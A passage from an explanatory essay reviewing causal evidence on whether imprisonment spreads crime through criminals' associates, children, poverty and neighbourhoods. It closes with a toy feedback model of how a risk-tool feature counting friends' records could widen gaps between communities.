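In a simple comparison, by contrast, associates of people who went to prison were 1.4 percentage points more likely to be charged than associates of people who didn't, even after Bhuller and colleagues controlled for age, education, work and criminal history. They attribute this to judges imprisoning people from troubled circles, whose associates would have got into trouble anyway. Prins's result could be biased in the same way because it also relies on statistical controls, though the controls were different and included comparing each boy with himself.

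### How much weight the 51 points can bear

The direction of the Norwegian result is much more certain than its size. The standard errors imply a 95 per cent range of roughly 16 to 86 points for associates and 8 to 57 points for younger brothers. The range for associates may be too narrow. The estimate divides the drop in charges by the link between a judge's strictness and prison, and in that sample the link is only about three times its standard error, which is borderline for this method. Dividing by such an uncertain number can put the estimate far off. The drop in charges before the division is more than four times its standard error, so the direction doesn't depend on the division.

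The estimated 32-point drop for younger brothers looks implausibly large. Only 30 per cent of them faced a charge within four years, so a drop that size is possible only if the brothers of borderline defendants were at much higher risk than the rest.

The results are what we would expect if associates influence each other. Prison had almost no effect on associates who lived further away or whose link with the defendant was older. Imprisoning a younger brother had no clear effect on an older one, and Bhuller and colleagues found no effect on spouses, sisters and children taken together. The drop was about as large among people two or three steps away as among direct co-offenders, which fits less well because influence ought to fade with distance. But both estimates are imprecise.

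The defendant's absence can't explain all of the drop, because prison terms averaged 4.8 months and the effect lasted through the second to fourth years. Crimes committed jointly with the defendant were too rare to explain it either. Bhuller and colleagues think the defendants changed and had a better influence on people around them. In their data, prison made defendants 24 percentage points less likely to face a new charge, compared with an average rate of 67 per cent. Norwegian prisoners have their own rooms, can take education and job training, and often serve their time in open prisons that resemble dormitories.

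The estimate applies to a narrow group. Bhuller and colleagues excluded defendants who had confessed, and only about 13 per cent of the remaining cases had a network that met their conditions. Defendants in that group were 25 years old on average, and 72 per cent had faced another charge in the previous year. The study compares prison with milder punishments such as probation, community service and fines, so it isn't direct evidence about Ben, whose judge was choosing between two and four years in prison.

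In the study's simulation, if all judges became about 7 percentage points more likely to imprison defendants, the share of defendants and their younger brothers with a new charge would fall by 2.6 per cent over four years. About three-fifths of that fall would come from the brothers.

Bhuller and colleagues released the study as a working paper in August 2018, before peer review, and the index EconPapers lists only working-paper versions. There doesn't seem to be a published rebuttal or a repeat of the network analysis with Norwegian data, so the best check is whether removing someone from a group of offenders in other ways has the same effect.

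### Removing partners and bringing them back

*Spillovers in criminal networks* (Lindquist 2024) found that when a co-offender died, the surviving members of the network committed less crime. The drop was largest among people who had offended directly with the dead person and smaller among those two and three steps away. The Norwegian estimates don't show this decline with distance. Deaths of well-connected offenders reduced crime more. This may be partly because offenders learn from each other how likely they are to be caught, and someone who loses a partner has less of that information.

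Unlike a prison sentence, a death is permanent and can't reform the offender, and it may frighten or sadden friends in ways that a conviction does not. Still, these deaths show that offenders affect each other, and that losing one tends to reduce crime among the rest.

Lindquist's study replaced Lindquist and Zenou's *Key Players in Co-Offending Networks*, which had put a number on this influence. They estimated a peer effect of 0.17, so that one extra crime by a co-offender leads to 0.17 of a crime by the person linked to them. That in turn affects the first person, and so on. For two people linked only to each other, the total is

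1 + 0.17 + 0.17² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.17) ≈ 1.2

crimes for each one that either would have committed alone. If everyone has three co-offenders, the total is 1 ÷ (1 − 3 × 0.17), or about 2. The same arithmetic applies to reductions, so a punishment that reforms one person also has a larger effect in a well-connected group.

Mertz studied the opposite event, a prisoner's release. Danish prisons released about 16,500 people with known crime partners between 1996 and 2012, some of them more than once. Mertz compared partners before and after a release with other people whose partners came out at a different time. After a release, a partner's monthly chance of committing a crime that led to a charge rose by 1 percentage point, or 15.6 per cent, and stayed higher for at least a year. The effect was twice as large when the two were of the same sex, similar age and origin, and from the same municipality.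 Partners of people imprisoned for property crime mainly committed more property crime, and partners of people imprisoned for violence mainly committed more violent crime, but there was no such match for drug crime.

These figures come from a preliminary draft, and they support a different conclusion from the Norwegian one. In Denmark, a prisoner's associates became more criminally active when the prisoner returned, as would happen if prison only temporarily interrupted a bad influence. In Norway, the associates stayed out of trouble for years after the defendant was free. The Danish comparison doesn't show whether prison made the released prisoners a worse influence, because everyone in it had a partner who went to prison.

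People also make new acquaintances in prison. *Building Criminal Capital behind Bars* (Bayer, Hjalmarsson and Pozen, 2009) examined more than 8,000 young offenders in 169 juvenile facilities in Florida. Officials don't assign youths to facilities at random, so the researchers compared youths who were in the same facility at different times, when the mix of other inmates happened to differ. They found that for burglary, petty theft, drug offences, aggravated assault and serious sex offences, being held with more youths who had committed that kind of crime made a youth more likely to commit it after release.

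The effect was mainly on youths who already had some experience of the crime in question. Boys with a history of burglary learned from other burglars, for example, but boys without one did not usually take it up. Results from non-residential facilities suggested that the youths there were forming networks close to home. Mertz describes a related finding by Billings and Schnepel that people leaving prison reoffended less if more of their criminal peers were locked up at the time.

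### Children and siblings of prisoners

Most people with a relative in prison did not commit crimes with that relative. A child whose parent goes to prison loses a carer as well as an influence. Children may also have no criminal record yet, so the effect on them matters more than the effect on partners in crime when asking whether punishment creates new offenders.

The Swedish evidence fits the vicious cycle best. In *The Intergenerational Effects of Parental Incarceration*, Grönqvist, Niknami and colleagues (2024) used the judge-assignment design and followed children for up to 20 years after a parent's trial. A parent's imprisonment raised a child's chance of being convicted as a teenager by 8.8 percentage points, or 46 per cent. It also lowered the chance of finishing high school by 14.1 points and of having a job at 25 by 24.6 points. The harm was concentrated in disadvantaged families,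 particularly where the parent left at home had a low income or problems with alcohol or drugs.

*The Economic Journal* published the study in December 2025. An earlier version, *The intergenerational effects of parental incarceration* (Dobbie, Grönqvist and colleagues, 2019), estimated that convictions rose by 10 points among the most disadvantaged children and found no detectable effect among better-off ones.

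Norris, Pecenco and Weaver (2021) found the opposite in Ohio in *The Effects of Parental and Sibling Incarceration*, using 30 years of records and the same kind of design. Having a parent in prison made children 4.9 percentage points less likely to go to prison themselves, and they lived in better neighbourhoods as adults. Imprisoning a sibling reduced crime by a similar amount. The records cover only the three counties around Cleveland, Columbus and Cincinnati, so they would miss offences by children who had moved away. Norris and colleagues checked voter and school records in the online appendix and found no sign that parental imprisonment caused families to leave.

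The table lists the estimates for relatives. The last column gives a 95 per cent range calculated from the published standard errors.

| Who went to prison | Whose later crime | Effect, percentage points | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older brother, Norway | Younger brother, any charge in four years | −32 | −57 to −8 | Bhuller and colleagues |
| Younger brother, Norway | Older brother, any charge in four years | +7 | −18 to +31 | Bhuller and colleagues |
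| Parent, Norway | Child's criminal activity | −3.5 | −22 to +15 | Norris and colleagues |
| Parent, Sweden (2019 version) | Child, charge as a juvenile | +5.4 | −1 to +12 | Norris and colleagues |
| Parent, Ohio | Child, charge as a juvenile | −6.4 | −11 to −2 | Norris and colleagues |

*Intergenerational Effects of Incarceration*, by Bhuller, Dahl and colleagues, found no evidence that a parent's imprisonment in Norway affected children's crime or school performance, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out either the harm found in Sweden or the benefit found in Ohio. The Swedish and Ohio estimates conflict, and Norris and colleagues could statistically reject the possibility that they were equal. Grönqvist and colleagues also cite a Danish study by Wildeman and Andersen, which found that a father's imprisonment increased crime among sons but not daughters.

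### Why the results might differ

One possible explanation is that prison affects relatives and friends in the same direction as it affects the person imprisoned. In Norway, prison made defendants less likely to reoffend, and their associates and younger brothers also committed less crime. Ohio parents committed less crime after prison, and so did their children. In Sweden, imprisoned parents were more likely to return to prison over the next six years, and their children were convicted more often. A study of Norwegian fathers found that prison had no effect on their reoffending or on their children.

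There are only four cases, and their estimates are noisy. For example, the 2019 version of the Swedish study found no effect on parents' own crime. But if the explanation is right, the social route amplifies the behaviour route, so a punishment that causes crime does more harm and one that reforms people does more good. Friends of prisoners in Harris County, Texas, where prison seems to have caused a good deal of crime, might then be worse off than friends of prisoners in Norway. The same worry applies to pretrial detention, which more consistently increases reoffending, but these studies cover arrests, sentences, releases and deaths, and none isolates the effect of pretrial detention.

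The effect on a child also depends on the parent, since a child may benefit when a violent parent leaves home but lose a lot when a mostly harmless one does. Norris and colleagues note that among parents whose sentence depended on the judge, 15.4 per cent in Ohio had a charge for violence and 34.1 per cent had a drug charge, compared with 5.3 and 11.1 per cent in Sweden.

Swedish parents lost about half their earnings after prison, while Ohio families showed no increase in evictions and did not end up in poorer neighbourhoods. Grönqvist and colleagues found no support for lost income as the cause of the harm to children, although many of their tests were imprecise. They think the likelier cause is the strain on the parent who has to bring up the children alone, which would explain why the harm is concentrated in families where this parent was already struggling.

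Deterrence could instead lower the risk. American sentences are much longer than Scandinavian ones and conditions are harsher, and Norris and colleagues suggest that seeing a parent go through this may deter children from crime. There is some evidence that fear of punishment spreads between offenders. Mertz cites a study by Drago and Galbiati of an Italian mass pardon, under which released prisoners would have to serve the rest of their old sentence if they reoffended. People committed fewer crimes when their peers had more time left on their old sentences.

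Imprisoning someone in a child's household can harm the child and still deter the child from crime. Gupta, Hansman and Riehl (2023), in *Community Impacts of Mass Incarceration*, matched court records in North Carolina to schoolchildren living at the same address. After someone in the household went to prison, children had 15 per cent more days of suspension, missed an extra half day of school a year, got into more fights and did slightly worse in maths and English. Yet the estimates for the children's own later crime agreed with the fall found in Ohio. We therefore can't infer from children's trauma that punishment creates new offenders, or from a fall in their crime that they are doing well. Even with the Ohio result, Norris's team concluded that the high costs of prison outweigh the benefits to some children, according to USC's *Research finds some kids could see benefits from a parent's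 incarceration*.

Most of the evidence on criminal friends, as opposed to children, is Scandinavian. Some researchers model imprisonment as a contagion that spreads from prisoners to the people close to them, but the Norwegian results are a reason not to assume that it raises those people's risk. They are not a good reason to assume that American prisons, where the average stay is 2.9 years, lower the risk of a prisoner's friends.

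### What reaches the questionnaire

The COMPAS question counts a friend from the first arrest onwards, so much of this influence between offenders would not change the answer. Bhuller and colleagues identified associates in the Norwegian network through criminal charges, so every associate had already been charged. Bayer and colleagues' finding that young inmates mostly reinforce each other's existing habits also suggests this. The answer would change only if a friend were arrested for the first time or the person's circle of friends changed.

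Prins's result is evidence that punished people end up with different friends, or at least with friends who behave differently. The Swedish result is evidence that punishing one person can lead to someone else's first arrest, though only for the children of those punished. The effect on children is probably small in scale. If using a feature sent 30 more parents to prison out of every 1,000 on trial, and each had one child, the Swedish estimate of an 8.8-point increase would mean two or three more of the 1,000 children being convicted as teenagers. The Ohio estimate of a 6.4-point decrease would mean about two fewer facing a juvenile charge.

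A person's answers to the COMPAS questions about whether a parent or friends have been in jail or prison can change without any change in that person's behaviour. Sending a parent to prison for the first time permanently changes the child's answer from no to yes. If the Ohio estimates are right, a tool that counted that answer would raise the child's risk score for an event that, on average, makes children less likely to offend.

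## Do poverty and neighbourhood cause crime, and does punishment deepen them?

For poverty to create a vicious cycle, poverty or a poor neighbourhood has to cause crime, and punishment has to make people or neighbourhoods poorer. Poverty and crime do go together. In 2008, Hyde Park, a mixed neighbourhood in Chicago, had 3 homicides per 100,000 residents, while the rate was nearly 20 times higher next door in Washington Park, where more than half of residents were poor (Sciandra, Sanbonmatsu and colleagues, 2013, *Long-term effects of the Moving to Opportunity residential mobility experiment*). But families with problems that lead to crime may also end up in the cheapest housing, and some people are poor because they have a criminal record. To separate cause from effect, researchers look for people whose neighbourhood or income changed for reasons that had nothing to do with them.

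### Moving out of a poor neighbourhood

The US government ran such an experiment, called Moving to Opportunity, with families in public housing in Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and New York. About 4,600 families volunteered between 1994 and 1997, most of them hoping to get away from gangs and drugs. A lottery divided them into three groups. One group received vouchers towards the rent of a private flat that could be used only in areas where at most 10 per cent of people were poor, and help finding a flat there. Another received vouchers without that restriction. The control group received neither vouchers nor help finding a flat.

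*Neighborhood Effects on Crime for Female and Male Youth* (Kling, Ludwig and Katz, 2005) uses arrest records for the families' children who were aged 15 to 25 at the end of 2001, on average 5.7 years after the lottery. The table shows the average number of lifetime arrests in the control group and how much the offer of a restricted voucher changed it. An asterisk marks an effect that is unlikely to be due to chance.

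| Type of arrest | Girls, control group | Girls, effect of offer | Boys, control group | Boys, effect of offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | 0.24 | −0.08* | 0.54 | −0.05 |
| Property crime | 0.16 | −0.06* | 0.47 | +0.15* |
| Drugs | 0.09 | −0.06 | 0.60 | +0.05 |
| All arrests | 0.61 | −0.23* | 2.02 | +0.16 |

Only 41 per cent of families offered a restricted voucher used it to move. If the offer made no difference to the rest, the effect on girls who did move was

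−0.225 ÷ 0.41 ≈ −0.55 arrests

per girl, which is a very large drop for a group that averaged 0.61. Boys did no better overall, and their arrests for property crime rose by nearly a third.

In the first two years, boys with the offer had about a third fewer arrests for violence per year than boys in the control group. The rise in property arrests came in the third and fourth years. Kling and colleagues found that boys and girls had moved to similar neighbourhoods, and that the same difference between the sexes appeared between brothers and sisters. Boys who moved did not report more racial discrimination. The researchers think the most likely explanation is that boys gradually learned that there was more to steal in richer areas, and were more able or willing than their sisters to steal it.

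Police in richer areas may also catch a larger share of offenders, which could raise arrests without any more crime. That can't explain the whole pattern, because it would have to raise arrests for boys and lower them for girls. Boys who received the offer also reported more behaviour problems, such as lying and disobedience, which suggests their conduct did change. But they didn't report more theft or other serious delinquency than the control group, so policing may account for part of the rise in their arrests.

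Sciandra and colleagues followed the same young people for ten years after the lottery and found that the early fall in boys' violence and the later rise in their property crime had both faded. By then the two groups' neighbourhoods had become more alike. Sciandra and colleagues concluded that crime depends more on where people live now than on where they used to live. If they are right, a bad neighbourhood does harm while someone lives there, but the harm doesn't build up, which makes a self-reinforcing cycle less likely.

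Among those aged 15 to 20, the voucher changed the number of arrests proportionally much more than the share who had ever been arrested. Most of the effect was on how often people already in trouble got arrested. A risk questionnaire that asks whether a friend has *ever* been arrested would miss most of this effect, as it would with the influence of friends.

### Is it the poverty, the crime or the neighbours?

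The experiment changed many things about a family's surroundings at once, so it is hard to say which mattered. Ludwig and Kling (2007) used the differences between cities and voucher groups to test whether violent crime is contagious, meaning that young people become more violent when there is more violence around them. Sciandra and colleagues summarize the results as showing that neither a neighbourhood's violent crime rate nor its poverty rate was generally a significant predictor of violence by the young people who moved there, while racial segregation was the best predictor.

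Damm and Dustmann (2014), in *Does Growing Up in a High Crime Neighborhood Affect Youth Criminal Behavior?*, did find a kind of contagion. From 1986 to 1998, Denmark spread refugees across its 275 municipalities in proportion to their populations. The officials who assigned families never met them, had only a questionnaire with details such as age, nationality and number of children, and ignored requests for a particular place. Damm and Dustmann found that better-educated parents had not ended up in places with less crime. They then looked at convictions between the ages of 15 and 21 among children who had arrived before they were 15.

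Boys whom officials had placed in municipalities with more young offenders were more likely to be convicted later. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of local young people with convictions raised a boy's chance of conviction by 5 to 9 per cent, but had no effect on girls. The number of offenders under 26 mattered most, especially those from the boy's own ethnic group. The number of crimes committed in the municipality and the share of adults with convictions had no such effect.

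The two studies may therefore agree more than they seem to. Ludwig and Kling tested the local rate of violent crime, which had no clear effect in Denmark either. The presence of young offenders whom a boy might get to know did have an effect there. This suggests that the COMPAS questions about neighbourhood crime are further from the cause of offending than the questions about friends. But the Danish result also shows that what looks like a bad choice of friends depends partly on where officials house a family or where it can afford to rent.

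The effect is modest, though. One standard deviation more young offenders in a municipality would raise a boy's chance of a conviction from, say, 30 per cent to about 32 or 33 per cent.

Moving to Opportunity involved only volunteers, who might have gained more or less from a move than other families. Eric Chyn (2018) studied Chicago families who received vouchers and had to move because the city demolished their public housing. He compared their children with children in similar buildings that were left standing. The children who moved had lower arrest rates, were less likely to drop out of school and did better at work as adults, according to *Neighborhood gangs crime spillovers and teenage motherhood*.

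The sociologist David Kirk studied adults leaving prison, who are closer to the people whom risk tools score. Hurricane Katrina destroyed much of the housing around New Orleans in 2005, so many prisoners released afterwards couldn't return to their old neighbourhoods. Kirk (2009) compared them with people released before the storm and found that moving to a different parish, the Louisiana equivalent of a county, made former prisoners substantially less likely to return to prison within a year. The storm also disrupted the police, the courts and the job market, so the comparison isolates the effect of moving less well than a lottery would. Still, the finding supports the idea that going back to the same streets and people makes some former prisoners more likely to reoffend.

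### Losing an income

Men in the poorest tenth of the US population are 60 times more likely than men in the richest tenth to receive a prison sentence over a five-year period. In Sweden, which has less inequality and a stronger welfare state, men in the poorest tenth are 20 times more likely. The evidence on whether money itself explains the gap differs between studies of people who lost an income and studies of lottery winners.

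Deshpande and Mueller-Smith (2022), in *Does Welfare Prevent Crime?*, studied young people who received Supplemental Security Income, a US cash benefit for people with disabilities and little money. Under a welfare reform that became law on 22 August 1996, nearly all recipients who had already turned 18 moved onto the adult benefit without a review. Those who turned 18 later had to show that they qualified under the adult rules, which are based on inability to work, and many of them lost the benefit, worth nearly $10,000 a year. The date works like the cutoff in a sentencing score, because people born a few weeks apart should otherwise be alike.

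Over the next two decades, losing the benefit raised the average number of criminal charges from 2.04 to 2.50. Charges for crimes that bring in money, such as theft, burglary, fraud and prostitution, rose by 60 per cent, while other charges rose by 10 per cent. The chance of being incarcerated in a given year rose from 4.7 to 7.6 per cent. Some young people found work instead, but those who lost the benefit were twice as likely to be charged with a crime that brings in money as to hold a steady job at minimum-wage level.

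By 2007 to 2012, many people who had kept the benefit at 18 had lost it too, and the gap between the groups in the share receiving it had shrunk from 45 to 14 percentage points. Yet the gap in charges for money-making crimes had grown. Deshpande and Mueller-Smith found suggestive evidence for two explanations. One is that some people with earlier charges carried on offending, perhaps because they had learned how or because a record kept them out of work. The other is that some people worked legally until the recession that began in 2007 and then turned to crime. The first explanation is a vicious cycle of crime and poverty, although it starts with a benefit cut instead of a risk score.

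From July 2002, Denmark paid newly accepted refugees without jobs about 40 per cent less in benefits than those who had arrived earlier, according to Dustmann, Landersø and Andersen (2024), in *Intended and Unintended Consequences of Welfare Cuts for Refugees*. The government wanted them to find work faster. They did, but only in the short run, and the cut increased poverty and subsistence crime, according to the same researchers' *Refugee Benefit Cuts* (2024). Their *Unintended Consequences of Welfare Cuts on Children and Adolescents* (2024) found large increases in convictions for violent and property crime among refugees who were teenagers when the cut affected their families.

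The cut also affected people who lost no money. *Welfare Programs and Crime Spillovers* (Jinkins, Kuka and Labanca, 2025) linked the refugees to their neighbours and found that crime rose among neighbours who were not Danish. It stayed higher even after the effect on the refugees had levelled off. The pattern suggests that young people from the same country influenced each other, which fits Damm and Dustmann's finding that offenders from a boy's own ethnic group influenced him most. It is also some of the best evidence that poverty could affect answers to the question about friends' records, since a poorer person's crimes seem to have drawn others into crime.

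### Winning the lottery

In *Does Wealth Inhibit Criminal Behavior?*, Cesarini, Isen and colleagues (2025) matched players in four Swedish lotteries to records of criminal convictions. One of the lotteries is a scratch card whose luckiest buyers appear on a morning television show and draw a second ticket, worth from about $7,000 to $744,000. Everyone on the show has already won, so only luck determines who draws a large prize and who draws a small one.

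On average, winning $100,000 raised a Swede's chance of a conviction over the next seven years by 0.19 percentage points, from a base of 3.8 per cent. That increase is small enough to be due to chance, but more importantly, the estimate is precise enough to rule out a fall of more than 0.11 points. In the United States, researchers used tax records to compare more than a million winners with people who won later. A win of $100,000 raised the chance of a prison sentence by 0.04 points, from a base of about 1.2 per cent. This is again consistent with no effect, and the data rule out a fall of more than 0.07 points. The winners' children were no less likely to get into trouble either.

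The prizes were large enough to matter. Spread over 20 years, $100,000 comes to about $6,000 a year, not far below the disability benefit in Deshpande and Mueller-Smith's study. There was also no sign of a protective effect among the poorest tenth of players, or among the tenth most likely to offend, judging by age, sex and past convictions, though the Swedish estimates for these small groups are imprecise.

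Cesarini and colleagues think the results conflict mainly because benefit programmes change incentives as well as incomes. A lottery winner keeps the money regardless of what they do. Disability benefits can stop if the recipient is incarcerated for more than a year, which gives them more to lose from committing a crime. The Danish benefit cut was part of a policy to push refugees into integration programmes. On this view, taking away a benefit causes crime partly by making people poorer and partly by removing a reason to obey the law.

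Age is probably another reason. The American winners were about 45 on average, an age when few people start committing crimes, while the young people who lost their disability benefits were 18. Cesarini and colleagues found no effect among winners under 50, but many of those winners were in their thirties and forties. The American lottery data also cover only state and federal prisons, so they would miss a shoplifting charge that ended in a fine or a few weeks in a local jail. The Swedish data do include convictions for minor offences. Finally, people may respond more strongly to losing money they need for rent than to gaining money they can save. Swedish winners tended to spend their prizes slowly.

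The effect of losing money on crime matters more to the vicious-cycle argument than the effect of gaining it, because punishment takes income away. The closest tests involve people with criminal records. In the United States, some people with drug convictions lose the right to welfare payments or food stamps, so the punishment directly makes them poorer. Cesarini and colleagues cite two studies in which losing these benefits increased crime and two that found no effect. The evidence on giving money to people leaving prison is also mixed. An experiment in the 1970s found that it reduced reoffending, but a larger, later experiment found no effect.

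Lack of money therefore probably causes some crime among young people with few other ways to get by, but it can't explain most of the difference in crime between rich and poor. In Sweden, people with 10 per cent more income are about 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points less likely to be convicted, and the lottery results rule out a causal effect of more than about 0.08 points. The rest presumably comes from things that make people both poor and likely to offend, such as addiction or a bad start in school.

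### What prison does to jobs, homes and cars

Humphries, Macaire and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Lasting Impacts of Incarceration*, studied people in Virginia with a first felony conviction. They compared people who went to jail or prison, for 15.6 months on average, with people who had committed the same type of offence and had the same sentencing guidelines score but were not incarcerated. The method compares how each group's situation changed, so the groups could differ at the start as long as they would have changed in the same way without incarceration. They had changed in the same way before the offence.

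Employment and earnings fell while people were in prison and recovered within about three years of sentencing. After seven years, people who had been imprisoned were slightly more likely to have a job than those who had not, possibly because courts had suspended part of their sentences on conditions that encouraged them to work. Even sentences of four to seven years did no lasting damage to employment or earnings. Many of those imprisoned had little to lose, though, since only 24 per cent had a formal job in the year before sentencing.

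Property and education did not recover. The table gives the effects seven years after sentencing.

| Outcome | Effect of custody, percentage points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Owns a home | −1.1 | −12% |
| Owns a car | −2.7 | −18% |
| Has enrolled in college | −1.4 | −15% |

Other members of the household did not make up the difference. The car data come from dealers and repair shops and don't record when someone sells or loses a car, so the true effect may be larger. Losing a car is worse than losing its value in money, because many jobs can't be reached by public transport.

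People who had worked steadily before their sentence lost a total of about $44,000 in earnings, compared with about $7,000 for the whole group, and their earnings stayed lower for up to seven years. This may help explain why Swedish parents in the study by Grönqvist and colleagues lost about half their earnings after prison, since people with stable jobs have more earnings to lose.

Other American studies mostly agree that prison has little lasting effect on work. In her review *Encouraging desistance from crime* (2020), Jennifer Doleac cites Kling's finding that longer sentences made no difference to employment and earnings in Florida and California. The exception is again Harris County, Texas, where Mueller-Smith found that harsher sentences hurt people's job prospects and increased their later offending. This fits the poverty route, which predicts that the two effects occur together, though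 prison could have caused each separately.

Everyone in the Virginia study had a felony conviction, so it measures the effect of going to prison on top of the effect of the record. A conviction can do harm by itself, for example when employers turn down applicants with records. Doleac also notes that people with records often have court debts, and that some states suspend their driving licences for not paying. Any harm from the conviction alone falls equally on both groups, so the comparison does not capture it.

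Detention before trial is different because it also leads to convictions. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018), in *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, used the judge-assignment design in Philadelphia and Miami. Released defendants were about 9 percentage points more likely to have a formal job three to four years later than similar defendants who stayed in jail. Detained defendants also received less in unemployment insurance and tax credits for low-paid workers. The researchers suggest that the convictions weaken people's ties to legal work. They found no net effect on crime, because detention prevented about as many offences before trial as it added afterwards. Humphries and colleagues cite a study by Slutzky and Xiu, which found that detention also increases bankruptcy and foreclosure when house prices are falling.

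### Can prison damage a whole neighbourhood?

Punishment could also affect crime through its effects on the neighbourhood. In 1998, the criminologists Dina Rose and Todd Clear argued that high rates of imprisonment can raise crime in a neighbourhood. Most people who go to prison also bring in money, look after children and keep an eye on the street. In Rose and Clear's account, removing a few of them makes a neighbourhood safer. But when it loses a large share of its young men each year, and others return from prison at the same rate, families break up and neighbours know each other less well, so fewer people step in when teenagers cause trouble. They called this constant removal and return coercive mobility.

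The theory predicts that as imprisonment rises from a low level, crime will fall at first, then rise once imprisonment passes some tipping point. Clear, Rose and colleagues reported this pattern in a 2003 study of neighbourhoods in Tallahassee, Florida.

The mechanism is plausible, since many studies find less violence in neighbourhoods where people trust each other and are willing to intervene, even after allowing for residents' own characteristics. It is harder to show that imprisonment weakens these ties. Neighbourhoods with more crime send more people to prison, so crime and imprisonment would rise together even if prison did no harm. To separate them, researchers would need places with similar crime and poverty but very different imprisonment rates, and American cities have hardly any. For this reason, *The Growth of Incarceration in the United States*, the National Research Council's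 2014 review, did not find the evidence strong enough to settle the dispute.

Kirk tested part of the theory using the hurricane, which changed where former prisoners lived for reasons unrelated to local crime. His 2015 study found that people leaving prison were more likely to go back when more of them lived in the same area. This supports the claim that returning prisoners can do harm when they are concentrated in a few places. It doesn't support the theory's more surprising claim, that taking people away raises crime. The Norwegian network study is evidence against that claim, since associates of people who went to prison got into less trouble. But Norway imprisons far fewer people, so its neighbourhoods may never approach a tipping point.

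Even if the theory is right, one harsh sentence hardly changes a neighbourhood. Ben's neighbours would give the same answers to the COMPAS questions about the area whether or not he went to prison. A vicious cycle could run through these questions only if many people in the same few streets received high scores.

### How much of the poverty route holds together

The links between poverty, neighbourhood, crime and punishment are strong in different settings. Neighbourhoods affect offending, but the effects differ between boys and girls and can fade. Losing money at 18 seems to increase crime for decades. Humphries and colleagues found that prison in Virginia cost people some of their assets, but they found no lasting increase in new felony charges. Theirs is the one study that measured prison's effects on both wealth and crime, and it did not find the full cycle, in which punishment makes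 people poorer and leads to more crime.

The size of the earnings losses may explain why. On average, prison cost people in Virginia about $1,000 a year in earnings over seven years, roughly a tenth of what the young people in Deshpande and Mueller-Smith's study lost. If charges rose in proportion to the money lost, prison would raise them by about 2 per cent, too little for most studies to detect. People who had worked steadily lost about $6,300 a year, which would raise charges by about 13 per cent. These estimates are crude and probably too high for adults, who may be less affected than 18-year-olds. But they suggest that prison's effect on crime through poverty is largest for defendants with jobs.

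A few weeks in jail before trial can also do the most damage to those defendants, so the poverty route looks strongest at bail, as the behaviour route did. Because the COMPAS violence score counts problems with work, someone who loses a job through detention could score higher at the next arrest without having become any more dangerous. This loop affects friends' records only if the person's poverty draws other people into crime, as the benefit cut in Denmark seems to have done.

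## How can a small difference grow over repeated decisions?

Most of the effects in the evidence so far are modest, but they may accumulate if the consequences of one decision feed into the next score. Researchers have built models to help work out how strong the links in such a feedback loop would have to be for a small difference between two people, or two communities, to become a large one. These models can't establish that the loop exists.

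### A model of friends' records

Consider a community in which people's friends all live nearby, so that punishing some residents can change other residents' answers about their friends. Let x be the average share of a resident's friends who have criminal records. Each year x changes as follows:

x next year = (1 − d)x + k + c(a + bx)

- d is the share of ties to friends with records that people lose each year, for example by moving away.
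- k is the yearly increase in x from causes other than harsh treatment.
- a + bx is the rate at which courts treat residents harshly. The rate would be a if nobody had friends with records, and b is the weight on the feature.
- c is how much each unit of harsh treatment adds to x.

This example uses the illustrative values d = 0.2, k = 0.02, c = 0.2 and b = 0.5, which are not estimates. Easton and Weston are alike except that a is 0.10 in Easton and 0.12 in Weston, perhaps because Weston's judges are slightly stricter.

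Without the feature (b = 0), x settles at 20 per cent in Easton and 22 per cent in Weston. Now the courts start using a tool that counts friends' records. In Easton, 0.16 of the original 0.20 is left after a year, and other causes add 0.02. The rate of harsh treatment is now 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20, which adds another 0.04, so x rises to 0.22. After ten years it is 33 per cent in Easton and 36 per cent in Weston. It stops rising when the yearly losses equal the yearly gains, which happens at

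x = (k + ca) ÷ (d − cb)

or 40 per cent in Easton and 44 per cent in Weston. The gap has doubled from 2 points to 4. The table gives the final levels for other weights on the feature.

| Weight b | cb ÷ d | Easton | Weston | Gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20% | 22% | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 27% | 29% | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40% | 44% | 4 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 80% | 88% | 8 |

The second column is the strength of the loop. When b is 0.5, a rise of 1 point in x leads to half a point more harsh treatment, which adds 0.1 points to x the next year. Because people lose a fifth of these ties each year, the original rise lasts five years on average, so it adds about 0.5 points in total. Those 0.5 points add another 0.25, and so on. The sum 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2, so the gap doubles. Lindquist and Zenou's estimate of how crime spreads between co-offenders involves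 the same kind of series.

The increase in x doesn't level off if cb is at least as large as d, because each round then adds at least as much as the one before. With b = 1, x would rise by 4 points a year in Easton and 4.4 points in Weston until the courts were treating everyone harshly. Since x can't exceed 100 per cent, the model reaches its limit at a slightly lower weight, about 0.8.

Weston's share is 10 per cent higher than Easton's in every row of the table. The feature multiplies both shares by the same amount, so it widens the gap in percentage points without changing the ratio. Someone who measures inequality by ratios would conclude that the feature had left it unchanged, even though the feature doubles the gap from two friends with records in every 100 to four.

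Part of the rise comes from courts treating more people harshly, not from the feature itself. With a weight of 0.5, courts in the two communities end up treating an average of 32 per cent of residents harshly. If they dropped the feature but still treated an average of 32 per cent harshly, with Weston still 2 points stricter than Easton, x would settle at 41 per cent in Easton and 43 per cent in Weston. The gap between the communities would halve, but the average would stay at 42 per cent.

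In the model, counting friends' records also prolongs differences left over from the past. Suppose the two communities have equally strict courts today, but x starts 10 points higher in Weston because of earlier policing. Without the feature, the gap shrinks to about 1 point within ten years. With a weight of 0.5, it is still 3.5 points after ten years. The effects of the old injustice fade in both cases, but they take about twice as long to fade with the feature.

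These results assume that c is positive. If harsh treatment reduces the number of friends with records, by deterring or reforming people, c is negative. With c = −0.1, x settles at 5 per cent in Easton and 4 per cent in Weston without the feature. With the feature at a weight of 0.5, x settles at 4 and 3.2 per cent. Weston, which is stricter, now has the lower share, and the feature narrows the gap from 1 percentage point to 0.8.

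So whether the feature feeds a vicious cycle depends on the sign of c, which is an empirical question. Prins's study of boys in Pittsburgh suggests that c is positive, while the Norwegian network study suggests it is negative. For the COMPAS question about friends who have *ever* been arrested, c may be close to zero, because each friend counts only once. If friends' arrests don't count towards the score, b is zero and the loop can't run through the tool.

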